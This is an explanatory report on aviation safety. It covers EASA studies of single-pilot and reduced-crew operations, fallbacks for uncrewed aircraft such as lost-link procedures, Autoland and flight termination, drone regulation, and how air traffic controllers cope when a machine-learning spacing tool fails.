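Manufacturers have asked EASA to consider relying more on the individual pilot in large airliners that now need two. Under extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot would fly alone during cruise while the other slept. Under single-pilot operations, there would be only one pilot for the whole flight. Both would have to be as safe as today's operations.

*Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) reports an experiment from research that EASA commissioned from a group led by the Dutch aerospace centre NLR. Nine crews each flew two scenarios in an Airbus A350 simulator, one with a sick passenger and one in which two hydraulic systems failed one after the other. In both, the captain left the cockpit and the first officer flew alone. After a call for help, the captain returned within a few minutes but was supposed to take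 no action and make no decisions until 15 minutes after the call, to allow for recovery from sleep.

In the hydraulic scenario, the first failure came ten minutes into the run. According to the logs, pilots called for help between 2 seconds and 3 minutes 34 seconds later, with a median of 23 seconds. (The report's text gives a range of one to three minutes.) These times show how widely trained pilots can vary when the procedure is clear and they have just read it. They are not reaction times in the flight-test sense, since one pilot deliberately dealt with the failure before calling.

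| What happened | How often |
|---|---|
| The first officer chose a diversion without waiting for the captain | 8 of 18 runs |
| The crew later corrected that first choice of airport | 4 of those 8 |
| The captain took part before the recovery time ended, in the hydraulic scenario | 6 of 9 runs |
| The crew left reverse thrust out of the landing calculation | 3 of 9 runs |
| The first officer rated mental workload at the maximum of 10 | 2 of 9 runs |

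One first officer chose Lisbon despite a notice that would have forced him to land with a strong tailwind. He noticed the mistake only while explaining the decision to the captain. Another accidentally switched off the autopilot just after the first failure. The three crews who left out reverse thrust needed such a long runway that they had to fly to London, about an hour further. The researchers could not tell whether these crews left it out by mistake or as a deliberate precaution.

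The study claims no statistical weight. Four corrections in eight decisions are compatible with a true correction rate anywhere between about 16% and 84%. The captains waited in a briefing room or a coffee bar, so they were never asleep. Every run used the reduced crew, so the study does not show how many of the same mistakes two pilots would have made together. Still, the second pilot corrected four decisions that no aircraft system corrected.

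Several participants asked for a system that would recommend a diversion airport based on the weather and the landing distance, which might have prevented the Lisbon mistake. But if the system used AI, the lone pilot would be the only check on its advice, at the moment of highest workload.

### Why EASA stopped short of approval

*Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) concluded that nobody could currently demonstrate equivalent safety for extended minimum-crew operations. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reported the same conclusion for single-pilot operations. The reasons fall into five groups.

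- **Incapacitation.** In an older simulator study, a fellow pilot took 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague was subtly impaired. The researchers found no single instrument that detects every kind of impairment. A visit from the cabin crew every 15 minutes could come far too late.
- **Fatigue.** In a separate Airbus A320 experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue while one pilot flew alone. Several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep.
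- **Sleep inertia.** A person's thinking can remain impaired for up to 35 minutes after waking. If the cabin lost pressure at 35,000 feet, a sleeping pilot might have only 15 seconds to wake up and put on an oxygen mask.
- **Cross-checking.** A system could check some predictable tasks, but the researchers found nothing that replaces a second pilot for all of them.
- **Physical needs.** The lone pilot would have to stay strapped in for up to two and a half hours. Healthy pilots need a toilet break about every two hours.

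The one favourable result in the A320 experiment was that crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not they had just cut short a rest period. But the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began, so this is little evidence of how well a pilot would respond after being woken to deal with one.

The conclusion is also limited to current cockpits, which EASA's project page takes as the reference. The page leaves open the longer-term question of whether flying with one pilot could be safe. Manufacturers told the researchers that new aircraft would have systems to monitor the pilot and support the handover, but did not supply the details, so the researchers could not assess them. EASA now plans to concentrate on "smart cockpit" technology, such as alertness monitoring and tools that reduce workload, while two pilots remain on board. That seems the right order,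 because a monitor that misses a sleeping pilot does little harm when another pilot is in the next seat.

### The unions and the manufacturers

According to Rutten and colleagues, manufacturers argue that cockpits are already highly automated and that better systems, new procedures and training could make up for the absent pilot during cruise. Airlines could then use fewer pilots on long flights. The argument is strongest for quiet hours of cruise with the autopilot working. In the hydraulic scenario, several pilots found the A350's checklists manageable alone, though they expected an older aircraft to be much harder.

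The European Cockpit Association replies that the industry wants fewer pilots and longer duty times at no cost, and that putting economic goals first tends to harm safety. The international pilots' federation IFALPA, quoted in Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*, welcomed EASA's conclusion but acknowledged that it was not final. The Air Line Pilots Association in the United States also opposes the idea. AFM.aero's *European regulator halts single pilot certification efforts amid safety and technology concerns* (2025) linked the pause to union opposition and expected Airbus to continue its research.

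Both sides have money at stake, the manufacturers in sales and the unions in jobs. Rutten and colleagues found no sign that regulators intended to relax the limits on duty times, and they expected little economic benefit without such a change. This weakens both the unions' prediction and the manufacturers' economic case for accepting the added risk. The unions have the stronger safety argument for now, because whoever wants to remove a safeguard bears the burden of proof, and the manufacturers have not shown what would replace it.

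### Failures that nobody foresaw

A safety assessment counts the accidents that pilots might cause or fail to prevent, but not the failures they handle that designers did not foresee. In 2010, an engine on a Qantas Airbus A380 burst after take-off from Singapore and damaged several other systems. The five pilots in the cockpit spent about 50 minutes working through the resulting messages, some of which called for actions they did not consider safe. They landed without injury to any of the 469 people on board.

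Figures for successful recoveries by pilots are scarce because investigators study accidents, while a recovery may be recorded only in a maintenance log. Using observations from airline cockpits, a 2013 working group of the FAA and industry found that crews dealt with an aircraft malfunction on about a fifth of normal flights. Most of these malfunctions were presumably minor, so the figure does not show how many accidents the pilots prevented.

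This resilience is a good reason to keep pilots informed and able to act, but a weak reason to count on them to handle a particular failure. When pilots recover from a failure no one foresaw, they add safety beyond what the assessment calculated. A designer who relies on them to correct a known weakness, as Boeing did with MCAS, uses up some of that extra safety in advance. In its framework for automation, the FAA acknowledges that traditional methods of assessing system failures do not consider the range of pilot behaviour.

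### When is the pilot a real backup?

An applicant can test its assessment by rating the failure again on the assumption that the pilot does not respond correctly. If the rating rises from major to catastrophic, the pilot is the redundancy, and the applicant should have to justify relying on the pilot as it would justify relying on any other backup.

Pilots can sometimes be counted on as the backup. An engine failure during take-off would often be catastrophic if the pilot did nothing. But the symptoms are distinctive, the procedure is short, and airline pilots rehearse it in simulators throughout their careers, so regulators have a large body of evidence on how pilots respond. They have no such evidence for the failure of a new AI component. Even if 30 ordinary crews all handled that failure correctly, the true share of crews who would mishandle it could still be nearly 10%.

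Applied to the AI functions discussed earlier, the test gives different answers even for the same component.

| Failure | Can the crew serve as the backup? |
|---|---|
| A tool suggests a poor cruising altitude | Yes. The pilot can ignore it, and nothing happens in the meantime |
| A camera draws a wrong centreline on a display in clear weather | Yes, if the pilot is looking at the runway |
| Camera guidance stops in fog, with a warning | Usually. The crew can climb away, which they have practised, but the designer must check the lowest height at which this works |
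| Camera guidance is wrong in fog, with no warning | No. The pilot has nothing to compare it with |
| A tool sets too low a speed close to the ground | Only if tests show that ordinary pilots notice and correct it in time |

Training or a better disconnect button would not help in the fourth case, because the pilot has no reason to use either. The design needs an independent check, such as the ILS comparison described earlier, to turn the silent error into a warning. The pilot can then handle the rest, provided the applicant has tested the response with ordinary pilots who do not know the failure is coming, and with every alarm the real failure would set off.

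## What replaces override when no pilot is on board?

A series of fallbacks replaces override, and each fallback covers only some of what an onboard pilot could do. A supervisor on the ground can intervene while the radio link works. If the link fails, the aircraft has to return, divert or land by itself, and as a last resort it can end its flight where few people are at risk. Authorities already accept such arrangements for small drones, but the FAA and EASA have yet to approve a passenger aircraft that depends on them.

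### What EASA means by limited override

In Issue 02 of its Concept Paper, EASA separates the higher AI levels by how much authority the user keeps. Authority here means the ability to make decisions without needing the other party's approval.

| Level | What the user can do | User's authority |
|---|---|---|
| 2A | Check every decision and intervene in every action | Full |
| 2B | Intervene in every action, although the AI takes some decisions itself | Partial |
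| 3A | Override selected decisions, after an alert, when safety or security requires it | Limited |
| 3B | Nothing, because no user takes part | None |

EASA's example of Level 3A is an operator who supervises a fleet of drones and terminates one drone's flight after an alert. Remote operation alone doesn't put a system at Level 3. A remote pilot who follows a single aircraft throughout its flight and can intervene in everything it does seems to fit the definition of Level 2.

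At Level 3A, the override is only as reliable as the alert, because a supervisor who is also watching other aircraft has no reason to check this one without an alert. A network that gives a wrong output with high confidence raises no alert, so an independent monitor has to raise it.

A lost link also complicates classification. EASA assigns each system one fixed level, based on its highest capability. If an AI component chooses a diversion airport whenever the link fails, nobody can override that choice. The system might therefore belong at Level 3B even if a supervisor is present for all but a few minutes of flying each year. EASA has deferred defining the exact boundary between Levels 3A and 3B to its Level 3 guidance. The levels apply only to systems that contain machine learning, so a designer could avoid the question by programming the lost-link response conventionally.

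Proposed Issue 03 contains the first version of that guidance. According to mefby, it describes two kinds of oversight for Level 3. Under remote oversight, a person intervenes only when the system raises an alert. Under delegated oversight, an independent "operational oversight system" emulates a watchful human. EASA intends both to satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act.

Delegating oversight to a system stretches the meaning of Article 14, which calls for oversight by people, though aviation rules need only take the article into account. In engineering terms, the oversight system would be another run-time monitor and, like the others, would need independence and a safe fallback.

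Responsibility is also unsettled. In its paper for the Asian and Pacific directors, EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants who remains responsible for a decision under advanced automation, and whether the human can realistically do what is expected when something goes wrong.

### One supervisor, many aircraft

Much of the commercial appeal of uncrewed aircraft comes from letting a few people manage many of them, which the FAA calls "one pilot to many". Suppose one supervisor has 20 aircraft, each averages one alert every ten hours, and each alert takes six minutes to resolve. While the supervisor deals with one alert, the other 19 aircraft raise new ones at a combined rate of 1.9 per hour, so there is about a 17% chance that another arrives before the first is resolved.

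That figure holds only if the alerts are independent. If all 20 aircraft carry the same neural network and fly into the same low sun, they may all need help at once, and the supervisor would take two hours to work through them. A designer should therefore assume that some aircraft will wait, and give each one a safe way to wait. A small multicopter can hover for a few minutes, but an aeroplane has to keep moving and needs a clear place to circle.

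The FAA framework also extends the designer's responsibility beyond the aircraft. The system description must include ground control stations and services from outside companies, and one system integrator must take responsibility for the whole. The safety assessment therefore has to cover a communications company's outage as well as a broken antenna.

### A lost link, step by step

Suppose an uncrewed cargo aeroplane is cruising at 160 knots. Its remote pilot uses a satellite link, with a ground radio as backup. A reasonable lost-link procedure would go like this:

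1. The satellite link drops out. Most interruptions are short, so the aeroplane keeps to its cleared route while a timer runs. In 30 seconds it covers about 2.5 kilometres.
2. The aeroplane switches to the backup radio. If that works, the remote pilot continues, but should plan to land early because no spare link remains.
3. If the radio is silent as well, the timer runs out and the aeroplane treats the link as lost. In the United States, its transponder then transmits the code 7400. The remote pilot telephones air traffic control and confirms what the aeroplane will do next.
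4. The aeroplane stays on its route for a few more minutes so that controllers can move other traffic. It then follows a contingency route that the operator loaded before take-off.
5. On the way, it must detect and avoid other aircraft without help.
6. If the link returns, the remote pilot checks the aeroplane's position, fuel and mode before taking control again. Commands that the pilot sent during the outage must have expired, or the aeroplane might make a turn that was right ten minutes earlier.
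7. If the link does not return, the aeroplane lands automatically. If it cannot reach an airport, it heads for an empty site that the operator chose in advance.

In step 4, predictability matters more than finding the best airport, because controllers have to clear a path for an aeroplane they cannot instruct. This is an argument against letting an AI component improvise the route, even if its choice would usually be better.

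The procedure also limits how much a safety assessment can rely on the remote pilot. Suppose both links fail together once in 1,000 hours and stay down for the last half hour of the flight. The aeroplane then has no supervisor for 0.05% of its flying time. If the automation makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours, an error will coincide with a lost link 5 × 10⁻⁸ times per hour, fifty times the guideline for a catastrophic failure condition. To stay within the guideline, the automation could make such an error at most once in 500,000 hours, even if the remote pilot caught every error while the link worked. The rate of unsupervised errors would be higher still if one electrical fault could disable both the radios and a flight sensor.

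A command link also exposes the aircraft to attack. If a supervisor can order an aircraft down by radio, anyone who successfully imitates the supervisor can too, so the link needs strong authentication.

### Emergency automatic landing as a precedent

Authorities have already approved Garmin's Autoland, which can take over a light aircraft and land it without help when the pilot can no longer fly. It was first certified in 2020 and is now available on more than 15 models (Walsh, 2026, *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft*). Both the FAA and EASA have approved it on the Pilatus PC-12 Pro (Ryan, 2026, *PC-12 PRO Autoland Gains FAA, EASA Approval*).

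Anyone on board can start Autoland with a button. Godlewski (2026) reports in *FAA Certifies Garmin Autoland for Epic E1000 AX* that passengers on that aircraft can reach a control from several places in the cabin. The system can also start by itself when the pilot stops responding or the cabin loses pressure. It then chooses an airport, announces its intentions to air traffic controllers in a synthetic voice, flies the approach, lands and stops the aircraft. According to Garmin, a pilot can cancel it at any time with the autopilot disconnect button or the autopilot key.

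Autoland was first used in an emergency on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft Super King Air 200 with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure over Colorado after leaving Aspen. Autoland started automatically, and the pilots put on oxygen masks and left it engaged. One of its messages to the tower was that it would make an automatic emergency landing on runway 30R in 19 minutes, according to *За първи път автопилот самостоятелно приземи самолет*, a report by Bulgaria's national broadcaster, БНТ Новини. The aircraft landed safely at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver.

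Autoland also sent controllers a false message that the pilot was incapacitated. The Latvian news site bb.lv's *Автопилот впервые в истории совершил аварийную посадку самолета* (2025) attributes the early confusion about the crew's condition to this message. The mistake did no harm here, because controllers would have given the aircraft priority anyway. On an uncrewed aircraft, a false status message would be more serious, because no one on board could correct it.

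The landing is encouraging but provides little evidence about aircraft without pilots. The operator said that the crew were ready to take over if Autoland malfunctioned, according to SlashGear's *First Emergency 'Autoland'*. Daleo (2026) notes in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* that this is the only recorded real-world activation. One success in one attempt rules out, with 95% confidence, only success rates below 5%, so the case for Autoland rests on its certification tests and analysis.

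How often an aircraft needs the system matters even more, because a very good emergency backup can be far too unreliable for routine use. Suppose a lone pilot becomes incapacitated once in a million flight hours, and Autoland fails in one emergency landing out of 100. Together these would cause one accident in 100 million hours. An uncrewed aircraft making one-hour flights with the same system would depend on it for every landing and would crash once in 100 hours.

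Autoland is not a precedent for machine learning either. None of these accounts mentions a trained model, and the FAA certified the system before EASA had published any guidance on approving one. Conventional software also suits Autoland's task, because the system can find airports in a database and follow satellite guidance to the runway, so it does not have to recognise the runway in a camera image.

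### Ending the flight

Unlike a passenger aircraft, an aircraft with nobody on board can be deliberately crashed as a fallback. A flight termination system stops the motors, and may also open a parachute or set the controls for a steep descent. The system should have its own power supply and trigger, because the flight computer may have failed. It also needs protection against accidental triggering, which destroys a healthy aircraft and may hurt someone below.

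The danger to people on the ground depends on how many there are. Suppose a falling drone kills anyone within an area of 20 square metres. Over countryside with 50 people per square kilometre, the average crash would kill 0.001 people. Over a city with 5,000 people per square kilometre, it would kill 0.1. To keep deaths below one per million flight hours, the drone could crash once in 1,000 hours over the countryside but only once in 100,000 hours over the city. (The calculation treats everyone as standing outdoors.)

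Such limits are useful only if the drone stays over the area used in the calculation. Containment means keeping it inside an approved volume of airspace, with a buffer on the ground beneath the edges in case it falls. If a drone flying at 25 metres per second and 120 metres up lost its motors one second after crossing the boundary, it would land about 150 metres past the boundary, ignoring air resistance. A parachute would soften the impact but require a wider buffer, because a drone descending at 5 metres per second in a wind of 8 metres per second would land about 220 metres past the boundary.

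| Substitute for override | Failures it covers | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Remote supervisor | Errors that raise an alert and leave time to act | A lost link, a silent error or several alerts at once |
| Automatic return or diversion | Lost link, bad weather ahead, some equipment faults | Wrong position data or a route into other traffic |
| Automatic emergency landing | Loss of the supervisor, or too little power or fuel to continue | No suitable site within reach |
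| Flight termination | Loss of control | People underneath, or a fault shared with the flight computer |
| Containment | An aircraft leaving its approved area for any reason | A wrong boundary or wrong position data |

### How drone rules use these fallbacks

The European drone rules, Regulation (EU) 2019/947, sort flights by risk. Small drones that stay low and within the pilot's sight fall in the "open" category and need no authorisation. Riskier flights fall in the "specific" category, where the operator submits a risk assessment and the national authority decides whether to authorise the flight. The "certified" category covers flights such as those carrying passengers and requires a certified aircraft.

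For the specific category, EASA accepts the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), which an international group of aviation authorities developed. The operator scores the risk to people on the ground from the drone's size and speed and the number of people below. Measures such as parachutes can lower this score. A second score covers the risk of hitting other aircraft. The two scores together give a level from I to VI, which determines how much evidence the operator needs in areas such as maintenance, training and design. SORA aims for no more than about one death on the ground per million flight hours, the same figure as in the calculation above.

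SORA applies the ban on single failures to the flight boundary rather than to the aircraft. When a drone flies next to an area where a crash would be much worse, such as a crowd, version 2.0 requires that no single failure take it outside the ground buffer. It also limits departures from the approved volume to fewer than one per 10,000 hours. An AI component could therefore be a single point of failure for the flight itself if a separate, simpler device enforced the boundary. This is the clearest case in current rules where an operator can use AI without first proving that it is highly reliable.

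The FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*, published on 7 August 2025, proposes a general US rule for drones that fly beyond the operator's sight. The rule, a new Part 108 of the federal aviation regulations, would replace individual exemptions. Drones would fly no higher than 400 feet, from launch sites with controlled access and over FAA-approved areas. Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations* adds that operators would have to ensure good communications coverage, particularly so that they could handle a lost link. The FAA also expects the person in charge to give a highly automated drone a few simple commands instead of steering it.

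As of early December 2026, the FAA had not issued the final Part 108 rule. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* gives 7 December as the legal deadline and reports that the rule had been under White House review since 10 July. In July, the Transportation Department's chief of staff told an industry audience that the final version would be very close to the public draft, according to FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*.

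The most disputed part of the draft concerns who gives way. More than half of the original comments addressed it, according to AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule*. Ray (2026), in *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule*, explains that drones would normally have priority over crewed aircraft, with four exceptions. A drone would have to give way to an aircraft that:

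- broadcasts its position electronically;
- flies in the controlled airspace around busier airports;
- is taking off or landing at an airport or heliport;
- flies over the most densely populated areas.

Elsewhere, if an aircraft does not broadcast its position, the draft would make its pilot responsible for avoiding the drone. The drone's fallback is then a pilot who may not see it in time. FAA guidance on collision avoidance allows 12.5 seconds for a pilot to see another aircraft, recognise the danger and move out of the way. A light aircraft at 100 knots and a drone flying towards it at 25 metres per second close about 950 metres in that time, and few pilots could spot a small drone that far away. Having both aircraft broadcast electronically is a more credible solution, and the FAA reopened comments in January 2026 largely to ask about it.

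### Four programmes for larger aircraft

Reliable Robotics, a Californian company, is adding automation to the Cessna 208B Caravan, a single-engine aeroplane that often carries cargo. In November 2023 it flew a Caravan with nobody on board while a remote pilot supervised from about 50 miles away. It has asked the FAA to certify the system under existing rules, without special conditions or exemptions. The company presents its automation as conventional software whose behaviour engineers can predict and verify, so the FAA has to accept the remote pilot and the communications link to the aircraft, but does not have to accept a neural network.

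Wisk, which Boeing owns, is seeking approval for an electric aircraft that would carry four passengers and no pilot. Supervisors on the ground would each watch several aircraft. Wisk has said that its automation will follow fixed rules instead of learned behaviour, but it still cannot use flight termination as a fallback, because a deliberate crash would kill the passengers.

In 2023 China's aviation authority issued a type certificate for EHang's EH216-S, a two-seat electric multicopter with no pilot on board. Staff supervise it from a command centre on the ground. Short, low flights along fixed routes are much easier to automate than an airline flight, because operators can survey the landing sites along the whole route in advance.

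Merlin, based in Boston, plans for its system to fly existing aircraft alongside a human pilot before flying any without one. It has sought approval first in New Zealand, with the FAA expected to follow. The system is meant to understand spoken instructions from controllers, and modern speech recognition nearly always relies on trained models. If the system mishears an altitude, the pilot on board can correct it.

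The companies that want to remove the pilot soonest say they are keeping machine learning out of the most critical functions, while the company that uses it most visibly says it is keeping the pilot. This fits EASA's refusal to accept AI at the highest assurance levels. It also means that the success of one of these pilotless aircraft would be weak evidence that a learned system can be trusted without a pilot.

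### Would removing the pilot remove the last fallback?

Pilots' unions argue that a person on board is the last defence when everything else has failed. Companies that want to remove the pilot reply that people are an unreliable defence because they fall ill, get tired and make mistakes. The FAA framework also credits automation with reducing loss of control, mid-air collisions and flights into terrain.

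A comparison needs three quantities besides the rate at which pilots themselves cause accidents. Let a be the rate of dangerous situations that the automation cannot handle. Let p be the share of those that a pilot on board would fail to rescue, and s the share that the remote supervisor and the other fallbacks would fail to rescue. If pilots cause accidents at a rate of e per hour, removing the pilot improves safety when:

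a × (s − p) < e

Suppose pilots cause one accident per million flight hours and fail to save the aircraft in 10% of dangerous situations, while their substitutes would fail in 60%. Removing the pilot is then safer only if such situations arise less than once every 500,000 flight hours.

The argument depends largely on *a*, which nobody knows well. Few records show pilots' successful recoveries, so an estimate based on accidents makes removing the pilot look safer than it is. Operators could get a better figure by flying the automation with pilots on board, recording every intervention, and working out what would have happened without it.

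The unions' argument is weakest for a small drone over farmland, where containment and termination can protect people even if the automation and supervisor both fail. It is much stronger for an aircraft with passengers, which has to reach a safe landing every time. Uncrewed cargo aeroplanes fall in between, because a crash would kill nobody on board, but a Cessna Caravan can weigh about four tonnes and shares airspace with airliners.

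## What happens in air traffic control when an AI tool fails?

Controllers go back to an older way of working, which is safe only if it can handle the traffic. A tool that lets more aircraft land each hour also leaves more aircraft in the air when it stops. The fallback therefore has to include a way to reduce traffic, but arrivals take time to fall because many flights have already taken off.

### Who approves a change

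A control centre is closer to a one-off than an approved aircraft design, which a manufacturer can sell hundreds of times, because the centre's safety depends on local runways, staff, procedures and traffic as well as on equipment. Regulation (EU) 2017/373 therefore requires the service provider to notify the authority and assess whether a change is safe before changing any part of its "functional system", which combines people, procedures and equipment. The authority chooses which changes to review according to their risk, and the provider cannot put a reviewed change into service until the authority approves it.

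Some equipment also goes through a separate check under Regulation (EU) 2023/1768. EASA certifies equipment that controllers use to talk to pilots, separate aircraft or prevent collisions. For navigation and surveillance equipment, the maker declares that the design complies, and most other equipment needs only a statement of compliance. Before certified equipment can go into use, the provider is still responsible for getting approval for the functional system that contains it, as EASA explains in Issue 02. Both regulations are on EASA's list of rules to amend for AI.

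In the United States, the FAA's Air Traffic Organization runs air traffic control and assesses its own changes under a safety management system. Its staff describe the system, identify hazards, analyse their risks, decide whether each risk is acceptable and plan how to reduce it. A separate FAA office oversees this work and must approve the safeguards for any hazard initially rated high-risk. Both offices belong to the same agency, so this check is less independent than the European one.

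The safety criterion also differs from the one for aircraft. A European provider can show that the service will be as safe as before, instead of meeting an absolute failure rate such as 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Accidents are too rare to compare directly, so the provider may compare proxies, such as how often two aircraft get too close.

### Software levels on the ground

The industry standard ED-153 grades air traffic software from SWAL 1, the strictest level, to SWAL 4. The level depends on how severe the effect of a software failure could be and how likely the failure is to cause it. Software can therefore receive a less strict level if controllers would probably catch its failures. If a provider overestimates how well controllers will catch them, the level it sets will not be strict enough, much as optimism about pilots lowered the severity rating of Boeing's MCAS.

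EASA expects the tool in the example below to need SWAL 3, the strictest level at which its current guidance allows machine learning. The local authority, the provider and the company that integrates the tool still have to confirm that level. If the local assessment required SWAL 2 instead, the guidance would not allow the tool to use machine learning.

### A tool that spaces landing aircraft

Every aircraft leaves swirling air behind it, called wake turbulence, which can destabilise the next aircraft. Controllers therefore traditionally keep landing aircraft a set number of nautical miles apart, a distance that takes longer to fly in a strong headwind. According to EUROCONTROL's *Stepping stones towards a safe AI in aviation* (2021), flying 5 nautical miles takes 122 seconds in a light headwind and 141 seconds in a strong one. If every pair of aircraft needed that spacing, the runway could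 handle 29.5 landings an hour in the light wind but only 25.5 in the strong one.

Time-based separation avoids most of this loss by keeping the time between aircraft constant. In the strong wind, 122 seconds corresponds to about 4.3 miles. Controllers cannot easily work out this distance for each pair because, as Borst, van Paassen and Mulder point out, the method turns a distance problem into a time problem. Controllers therefore need a tool that draws the right distance on the radar screen.

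The tool in EASA's example, which EUROCONTROL developed, puts two markers behind each landing aircraft. One shows the minimum separation that must remain when the leading aircraft reaches the runway. The other adds room for compression, which happens when the leader slows down before the follower does and the gap between them shrinks. A machine-learning model predicts how long the follower will take to fly the final approach, and other models add a buffer for uncertainty.

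EUROCONTROL compares the time gaps between pairs of aircraft under the new tool with those under the distance rule in light wind. It finds the gap that only 1% of pairs fall below under the distance rule, and requires that no more than 1% fall below that gap with the tool in any wind. Similar limits apply at 10% and 50%. The test must also hold for subsets of the data, such as individual aircraft types and wind conditions.

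There is too little data to show this for every combination. For a rare aircraft type, it would take about 300 landings to support the limit with 95% confidence, even if none fell below the 1% gap. A type that lands once a week would need nearly six years, though EUROCONTROL allows a small tolerance that shortens this somewhat. A selector, which does the job of the input monitors described earlier, therefore uses the machine-learning models only in conditions for which they have passed and otherwise switches to conservative models without machine learning.

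EASA classifies the tool as Level 1B because it only assists and the controller keeps full authority. But EASA also says that controllers have not traditionally calculated the compression marker themselves, are not trained to do so and must rely on the tool for it. They can always override the tool by leaving a larger gap, but it is harder for them to judge whether the gap on the screen is too small.

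### When the markers disappear

Researchers from EUROCONTROL and the British provider NATS assessed the same kind of tool, without focusing specifically on machine learning, in the SESAR Joint Undertaking's *SESAR Solution PJ.02-01-04 SPR-INTEROP/OSED for V3* (2022). SESAR is Europe's air traffic research programme. Together, the assessment and EASA's example describe several degraded modes, in which part of the service continues.

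| What is missing | What the tool still shows | What controllers do |
|---|---|---|
| Enough data to trust the machine-learning models | Markers from a conservative model | Continue, with larger gaps |
| The wind forecast | The minimum-separation marker under the distance rule, or both markers from a cautious wind estimate | Judge compression themselves if its marker is missing |
| The arrival sequence | Markers for aircraft already established on final approach | Space the other aircraft by the distance rule |
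| The whole tool | Nothing | Space every aircraft by the distance rule, turning some away |

If the whole tool fails in the strong headwind, with a line of aircraft 4.3 miles apart, controllers should see at once that the markers have gone. They also need an alert that identifies the cause, because without one they may hesitate before switching to the distance rule.

When the display fails, each pair of aircraft is still 122 seconds apart, but controllers can no longer see how much room each pair needs. Every pair is also now about 0.7 miles short of the 5-mile rule. Under the SESAR assessment, an aircraft can therefore continue if it is established on final approach, flying at a steady 160 knots and behind its compression marker. The others must break off or go around while controllers restore the larger spacing.

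For aircraft farther out, the correction accumulates along the line. The first follower has to drop back 0.7 miles, the second 1.3 and the fifth 3.4. If the sixth leaves the line, the seventh is already in the right place. Controllers therefore have to remove about one aircraft in seven and give speed and heading instructions to most of the rest. The SESAR assessment predicts that workload will peak at this point and assumes that at least one pair of aircraft will get too close before controllers correct the spacing.

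Flights already on their way keep arriving at 29.5 an hour, but the runway can now take only 25.5. If flow managers can delay only flights that have not yet taken off, and the average flight lasts an hour and a half, about six extra aircraft will need somewhere to wait before the reduction in arrivals takes effect. Regulation 2017/373 requires providers to have contingency plans for a serious loss of service. For this tool, a useful plan would set the reduced landing rate in advance, specify where the extra aircraft will wait and name the person who can order the reduction.

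A tool failure on a windy day leaves the airport worse off than it was on windy days before it had the tool. The landing rate is the same, but on those earlier days flow managers could see the wind coming and reduce traffic beforehand. The comparison with windy days is also less reassuring for tools that raise capacity in all weather. EUROCONTROL's *RWY Throughput Enhancement Solutions* claims that spacing based on how long each aircraft occupies the runway can increase arrivals by 5 to 10% or more, depending on the traffic. If airlines schedule flights around the extra capacity, the airport depends on the tool every day.

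### When the markers are wrong

A wrong marker is more dangerous than a missing one because controllers will keep using it. The SESAR assessment accepts that lost markers may bring aircraft briefly too close on 2 approaches in 10,000, or about once a fortnight at an airport with 135,000 landings a year. It accepts that unnoticed errors in markers may cause a serious loss of separation (more than half a mile) on only 2 approaches in a million, or about once in four years at the same airport.

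Errors are harder to see under time-based separation, the mode that adds capacity, than under the distance rule. If the tool uses the wrong wind under the distance rule, followers keep closing to less than their minimum spacing as the leader slows, so controllers soon suspect a fault. Under time-based separation, the wrong wind produces the wrong minimum, and aircraft can comply with it while flying too close together. A separate monitor therefore has to compare the forecast wind with the actual wind and warn controllers if they differ significantly.

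Fixed limits on the markers reduce the harm from a bad prediction. In EUROCONTROL's design, the tool never shows less than the minimum radar separation, whatever the machine-learning models predict. If that minimum were 2.5 miles, an aircraft wrongly placed at that distance in the strong headwind would be about 70 seconds behind the leader instead of 122. The limit helps prevent a collision, but the follower could still fly into a dangerous wake.

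Controllers can reject the spacing advice for a pair of aircraft by hiding the pair's markers, but this also removes its alerts for excessive speed and closing gaps. A controller who hides a suspect marker therefore loses these alerts when they might be useful. It would be safer to let controllers reject the advice and keep any alerts that do not depend on it.

Over-reliance affects controllers as well as pilots. In simulator experiments published in 2005, Ulla Metzger and Raja Parasuraman gave working controllers an aid that predicted conflicts between aircraft. The aid helped them while it was reliable, but when it missed a conflict, they were worse at detecting it than when they worked without the aid. The experiments covered en-route traffic, so they do not show how often controllers would miss a bad landing marker. A provider could find out with the same kind of unannounced simulator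 test that pilots need, run at peak traffic.

The SESAR assessment also calls for regular practice in spacing aircraft without markers. Without it, controllers may lack the skills that the fallback procedures require. The practice should include heavy traffic, because a controller who can space ten aircraft an hour by hand may not be able to space 25.

### Ninety seconds without radar at Newark

The outages at Newark Liberty International Airport, near New York, in spring 2025 show what controllers can do when both their displays and their backup fail, although the outages did not involve AI. Controllers in Philadelphia handle aircraft approaching and leaving Newark. A system in New York processes their radar data and sends it to them over telecommunications lines, so losing the connection can blank their screens even if every radar is working.

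On 28 April, the main data line serving Newark's air traffic controllers failed. Bloomberg Government's *Newark Backup Data Line Failed Before 90-Second Radar Outage* (2025) quotes an FAA official telling a Senate panel that the backup "did not kick in like it was designed to do". AIN's *Newark ATC Failures Led to Need for Controller Trauma Leave, FAA Says* (2025) reports that controllers could not see aircraft or talk to them for about 90 seconds.

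An aircraft flying at 250 knots covers more than 6 nautical miles in 90 seconds, about twice the usual minimum separation between aircraft near an airport. During that time, safety depends on instructions that controllers gave earlier, the procedures pilots follow when they lose contact, and onboard collision warning equipment. Controllers can prepare for such a gap by never leaving two aircraft on paths that will soon conflict unless someone intervenes, though this is harder when aircraft are spaced more closely.

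Several more failures followed in May.

| Date | What failed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 9 May | Radar display and communications, for about 90 seconds | A controller told a FedEx crew that the screens had gone black and handed the flight over |
| 11 May | The main line | The backup worked and the radar stayed on |
| 19 May | Radio, for about two seconds | Aircraft remained safely separated |

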